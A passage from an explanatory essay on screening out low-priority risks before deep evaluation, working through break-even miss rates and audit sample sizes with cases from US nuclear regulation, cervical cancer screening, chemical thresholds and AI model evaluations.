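Suppose one miss does as much harm as losing 100,000 person-days of work. The saving then pays for only 0.062 of a miss, so the organisation can afford one miss in about 16 lists of this size. The general formula is:

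break-even miss rate = saving ÷ (number of dropped risks × cost of a miss)

The break-even rate here is 6,200 ÷ (160 × 100,000), or about 0.039%. If more than about 1 in 2,600 dropped risks is serious, screening loses more person-days than it saves. If a miss loses only 1,000 person-days, the break-even rate is 3.9%, or about six of the 160 dropped risks.

Misses this serious justify a more careful first pass. Spending two days on each risk instead of one would add 200 person-days per list, which is worthwhile if it prevents one miss in every 500 lists.

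The break-even rate assumes that the organisation could evaluate all 200 risks. With only 1,800 person-days available and no screen, it could evaluate 45 risks and would leave 155 unexamined. Screening would take as much time as five of those evaluations but would give the organisation a reason for choosing the other 40. Such an organisation should probably screen even if its miss rate is above break-even, but a rate that high is a good reason to hire more evaluators.

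### When deep evaluation misses things too

The calculation so far assumes that a deep evaluation catches every serious risk. If it catches only half, then half of the serious risks that assessors drop would have been missed even with a deep evaluation, so the break-even rate doubles to about 0.078%.

People may never agree on whether a closer look would have helped. Southern California Edison installed new steam generators at its two San Onofre reactors in 2010 and 2011. NRC rule 50.59 lets the owner of a US nuclear plant make some changes without the agency's prior approval, and Edison relied on its own evaluation under that rule. In January 2012 one of the new generators leaked. *Review of Lessons Learned* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) traces the damage to a design error that made conditions inside the generators harsher than expected. Edison announced in June 2013 that it would close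 both reactors permanently.

*NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), by the NRC's Office of the Inspector General, examined whether an NRC review could have caught the steam generator problem at San Onofre. A former NRC official told the investigators that the agency would not have approved the design, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*. But NRC inspectors had missed a chance to notice the design changes in 2009. Dapas and colleagues called the faults in the agency's oversight "tangential to the technical cause", and NRC (2015) concluded that the 50.59 rule was suitable for replacing large components. The official had the benefit of hindsight, the agency was judging its own rule, and the decision can't be rerun to test either view.

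San Onofre also shows that how bad a miss is depends on which harms people count. The leak exposed a member of the public to an estimated 0.00005 millirem of radiation, a tiny fraction of the yearly limit of 100, but the owner lost two reactors.

### How many clean checks it takes

An organisation can estimate its miss rate by choosing dropped risks at random and evaluating them in depth. If a share p of the dropped risks are serious, the chance that n random checks find none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit on p of about 3/n. For example, after 100 checks with no misses, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

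| Cost of a miss (person-days) | Break-even miss rate | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9% | about 77 |
| 10,000 | 0.39% | about 770 |
| 100,000 | 0.039% | about 7,700 |

The organisation dropped only 160 risks, so it cannot make 7,700 checks. Evaluating all 160 would take 6,400 person-days, more than screening saved. If it found no misses, it would know that those 160 risks were safe to drop, but the upper limit on the miss rate for similar lists in future would still be 1.9%, or 48 times the break-even rate. To bring that limit below the break-even rate, the organisation would have to check every dropped risk on 48 such lists and find no misses. Its screen and the kinds of risk would also have to stay the same throughout, and AI systems change far too quickly for that.

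For catastrophic harms, confidence that a risk was safe to drop therefore has to come from the argument for the bound. The retailer would learn almost nothing about whether its refund cap works by evaluating dozens of unrelated dropped risks.

Random audits work much better for frequent, modest harms. If each miss loses 1,000 person-days, the organisation could check about 20 dropped risks on each of four lists. This would take 800 person-days per list, or 13% of the saving. If it found one miss, it would need about 120 checks in total, with no further misses, to show that the miss rate was below 3.9%.

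Audits can also expose a bad screen quickly, even if they cannot prove that a good one is safe enough. If 5% of dropped risks are serious, checking 60 dropped risks at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one serious risk.

An imperfect deep evaluation does not change the number of checks needed. If deep evaluation catches half of the serious risks, the audit finds only half of the misses, but those are the only ones that deep evaluation would have prevented. The audit therefore still measures whether screening is worthwhile, but not how much danger remains, because it leaves out every risk that both methods overlook.

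False alarms in the audit are a bigger problem. *Error Rates in Cervical Cytological Screening Tests* describes how a Manchester clinic retested a sample of women three months after a negative smear and used the number of positives to estimate how many cases it had missed. The estimate is useful only if false positives are rare enough to ignore. Suppose 1 in 1,000 negative results is wrong, and the retest catches all of these but also wrongly flags 1 in 100 healthy women. About ten of every eleven apparent misses will be false. An auditor looking for rare misses therefore needs a way to confirm each apparent miss.

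### Testing a screen on known cases

A method that takes less work is to give assessors risks already known to be serious and count how many they drop. Suppose each list of 200 risks contains one serious risk on average. To keep expected misses below 0.062 per list, assessors must drop less than 6.2% of serious risks. By the same 3/n rule, they would show this if they sent all of about 48 known serious risks on to deep evaluation. At 1 person-day per risk, the test would take about 48 person-days.

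This is far less work than 7,700 deep evaluations, but it relies on a guess about how many serious risks the list contains. If there are ten, the test needs about 480 known cases. These cases must also resemble the serious risks that nobody has recognised yet, and there may be no known cases for new kinds of AI catastrophe.

The NRC ran a test of this kind while developing a screen for problems that its inspectors find at nuclear plants. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for the At-Power Significance Determination Process* (2020), staff applied the screening questions to 13 events and faults from 1996, each with a conditional core damage probability above 1 in a million. The screen dropped none of them, but with only 13 cases, it could still miss about one serious problem in five. The agency has since revised the questions and added new ones, but did not think the changes were large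 enough to justify another test. Staff may still evaluate a dropped problem in detail if they suspect that it matters.

### What real audits have found

#### Changes to nuclear plants

Under the rule that Edison used at San Onofre, owners screen about 475 changes a year for each reactor and give only about five of them a fuller evaluation, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59* (2016). NRC inspectors then check a sample of the owners' work.

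According to figures in NRC's *Inspection Procedure Assessment Summary and Outline of Proposed Changes* (2019), inspectors examined 3,376 samples from 2013 to 2017 and recorded 94 findings, or 2.8%. None was above the lowest grade of significance. The samples included full evaluations and completed modifications as well as dropped changes. Even if they had all been random checks of dropped changes, the 95% upper limit on the rate of serious misses would be 0.09%, more than twice the break-even rate of 0.039%. Inspectors spent about six hours on each sample, which may be enough to spot faulty paperwork but probably not a design error like the one at San Onofre.

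The number of findings also depends on how hard inspectors look. The NRC halved the time for these inspections from two weeks to one, and findings fell from 3.3% of samples in 2016 to 1.3% in 2017. It had also moved some of the work to another inspection, but its regional staff attributed the drop to the shorter time. An organisation's apparent miss rate may therefore fall when it cuts its audit budget.

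#### Problems that inspectors find

The NRC rates problems at plants as Green, White, Yellow or Red, from least to most serious. For years its rechecks concentrated on problems rated above Green. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC’s Significance Determination Process* (2002) reports that in the system's first year, staff initially rated 632 problems Green and 26 higher. Staff reanalysed 11 of those 26, which had gone through a deliberately conservative second stage, and lowered two to Green.

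Later rules required an independent audit of every finding above Green, but the NRC could not produce records of these audits, according to its Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Significance Determination Process for Reactor Safety* (2016). Even if every audit had been done, they could have revealed only false alarms, because they would not have covered a serious problem wrongly rated Green.

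Inspectors also discard some problems as minor before assigning a colour, and generally do not document them. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC’s Nuclear Power Reactor Inspection Issue Screening* (2021) found that staff followed the screening guidance. But without a record, nobody can draw a random sample of the discarded problems.

NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process (ROP) Self-Assessment ROP Implementation Audit* (2023), the current audit procedure, covers minor problems that inspectors have documented. Auditors visit one region a year, usually examine 10 to 20 cases per question, and judge whether staff followed the rules. Twenty clean cases would leave an upper limit of about 15% on the error rate, and a case can follow every rule and still be a miss. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2024* (Aird, 2025) reports that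 the latest audit found one region's work effective and uniform, and that the agency is reviewing its self-assessment programme.

#### Cervical screening

Doctors have an advantage over most risk assessors, because cancer registries eventually reveal many of the cases that screening missed. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* (Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski, 2023) describes a Polish audit that matched screening records with the national cancer registry to find women whose slides had looked normal up to 42 months before a cancer diagnosis. The auditors mixed each slide with two others so that readers would not know which ones were being audited. Three experienced pathologists then read all the slides independently, and at least two had to agree.

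Audits of this kind have produced very different results. *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening* (Macios and Nowakowski, 2022) reports four analyses that found abnormal cells on 52% to 61% of false-negative slides, and others that found them on only 4.6% to 15%. These percentages cover only slides from women who turned out to have disease. The share of all normal results that are wrong is much lower, because most women screened are healthy.

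This difference explains why a random audit can be falsely reassuring. *Poor Cervical Cancer Screening Attendance and False Negatives* compares two groups of smears that readers had originally called negative. Reviewers found abnormal cells in 16 of the 61 smears from women who later developed cancer and in none of the 122 from women without disease. A random sample of negative smears would come almost entirely from women without disease, so an auditor could find nothing wrong even though readers had missed abnormal cells in about a quarter of the smears from women who later developed cancer.

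*Technological advances* explains that laboratories in Wales instead gave every negative slide a second look of about 60 seconds, because experts considered this as good at preventing misses as fully rereading 10% of them. At least two laboratories added known positives to test the quick check. In the invented example, a second one-day look at all 160 dropped risks would take 160 person-days, while a deep evaluation of 10% would take 640. The quick look could also correct misses among all 160, provided the second assessor doesn't repeat the first one's mistake.

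#### Chemicals and AI

For chemicals, the failure rate of about 5% comes from the animal studies that toxicologists used to set the thresholds, not from an independent audit of chemicals that assessors later dropped.

In AI, Anthropic's search of its transcripts for break-ins resembles the Welsh method, but it cannot show how often a first pass screens out a dangerous model. OpenAI's planned deep dives could show this if the company chose some low-scoring models at random and published the results.

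### Who sets the criterion and who checks it

An organisation that decides how many misses to accept may not count harm to other people. If a miss causes a loss of 100,000 person-days but the organisation bears only 1% of it, or 1,000 person-days, its break-even rate is 3.9% instead of 0.039%. Even honest, competent assessors could then use a screen that is a hundred times too lax once harm to others is counted.

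*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) calls the choice of acceptable AI risk a political question that governments were leaving to the leading companies. It also points out that society bears the combined risk from all these companies, so regulators need common methods to see the total. This is a strong argument for someone outside the company to set the criterion. The argument is weaker for a retailer's refund losses, which fall mostly on the retailer, than for a data leak, where customers would bear much of the harm.

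Whoever sets the criterion, someone other than the original assessor should check the dropped risks. An assessor who reviews their own work tends to repeat the same assumptions and may have a reason not to find mistakes. The reviewer should choose the sample, see the recorded reason for each decision and be able to order a deep evaluation. For a rare, catastrophic risk, the reviewer should spend the time trying to refute the argument for the bound instead of sampling.

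In US nuclear regulation, owners screen changes, the NRC inspects their work, and the Inspector General audits the NRC. Even so, the NRC Office of the Inspector General found in 2016 that one inspector with more than ten years' experience had to research the origins of the 50.59 rule to learn what counted as more than a minimal increase in risk. Independent reviewers need a clear definition of a mistake as well as the freedom to report one.

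Layers of review can also weaken together. In October 2016, the NRC stopped reviewing the evaluation summaries that owners submit every two years, because managers thought inspections would be enough. Two months later, it halved the time for those inspections.

### What evidence would settle the dispute

People on each side rarely say what would change their minds, but their arguments suggest the following tests.

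| Position | Evidence that should count as settling the matter |
|---|---|
| Drop risks with a low enough bound | Tests confirm the assumptions behind each bound, and the dropped risks together stay below a set total |
| Use a generic safe level | Full studies of randomly chosen dropped chemicals find that no more than about 5% have a safe level below the threshold |
| Start with light tests of AI models | Few or no models that fail the light test pass a realistic one after thorough elicitation |
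| Rank risks but drop none | Attackers rarely exploit the lowest-ranked flaws, even after they learn how defenders rank them |
| Use best estimates from the start | Comparable organisations try both methods, and one prevents more harm for the same effort |
| Evaluate every important AI system in depth | Independent reviewers with full access cannot find a serious gap in the argument for a bound |

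Random audits could provide much of the evidence about chemicals and light tests, but they would do little to persuade a security engineer who expects attackers to change their behaviour, or an AI evaluator who thinks the next model will differ from the last.

Even with good data, someone would still have to decide how much confidence is enough. Mougan and colleagues give no figure, and say that balancing the burden of a test against what it reveals requires a "normative judgment". The break-even formula can turn that judgement into a number, but only after somebody has decided how bad a miss would be.
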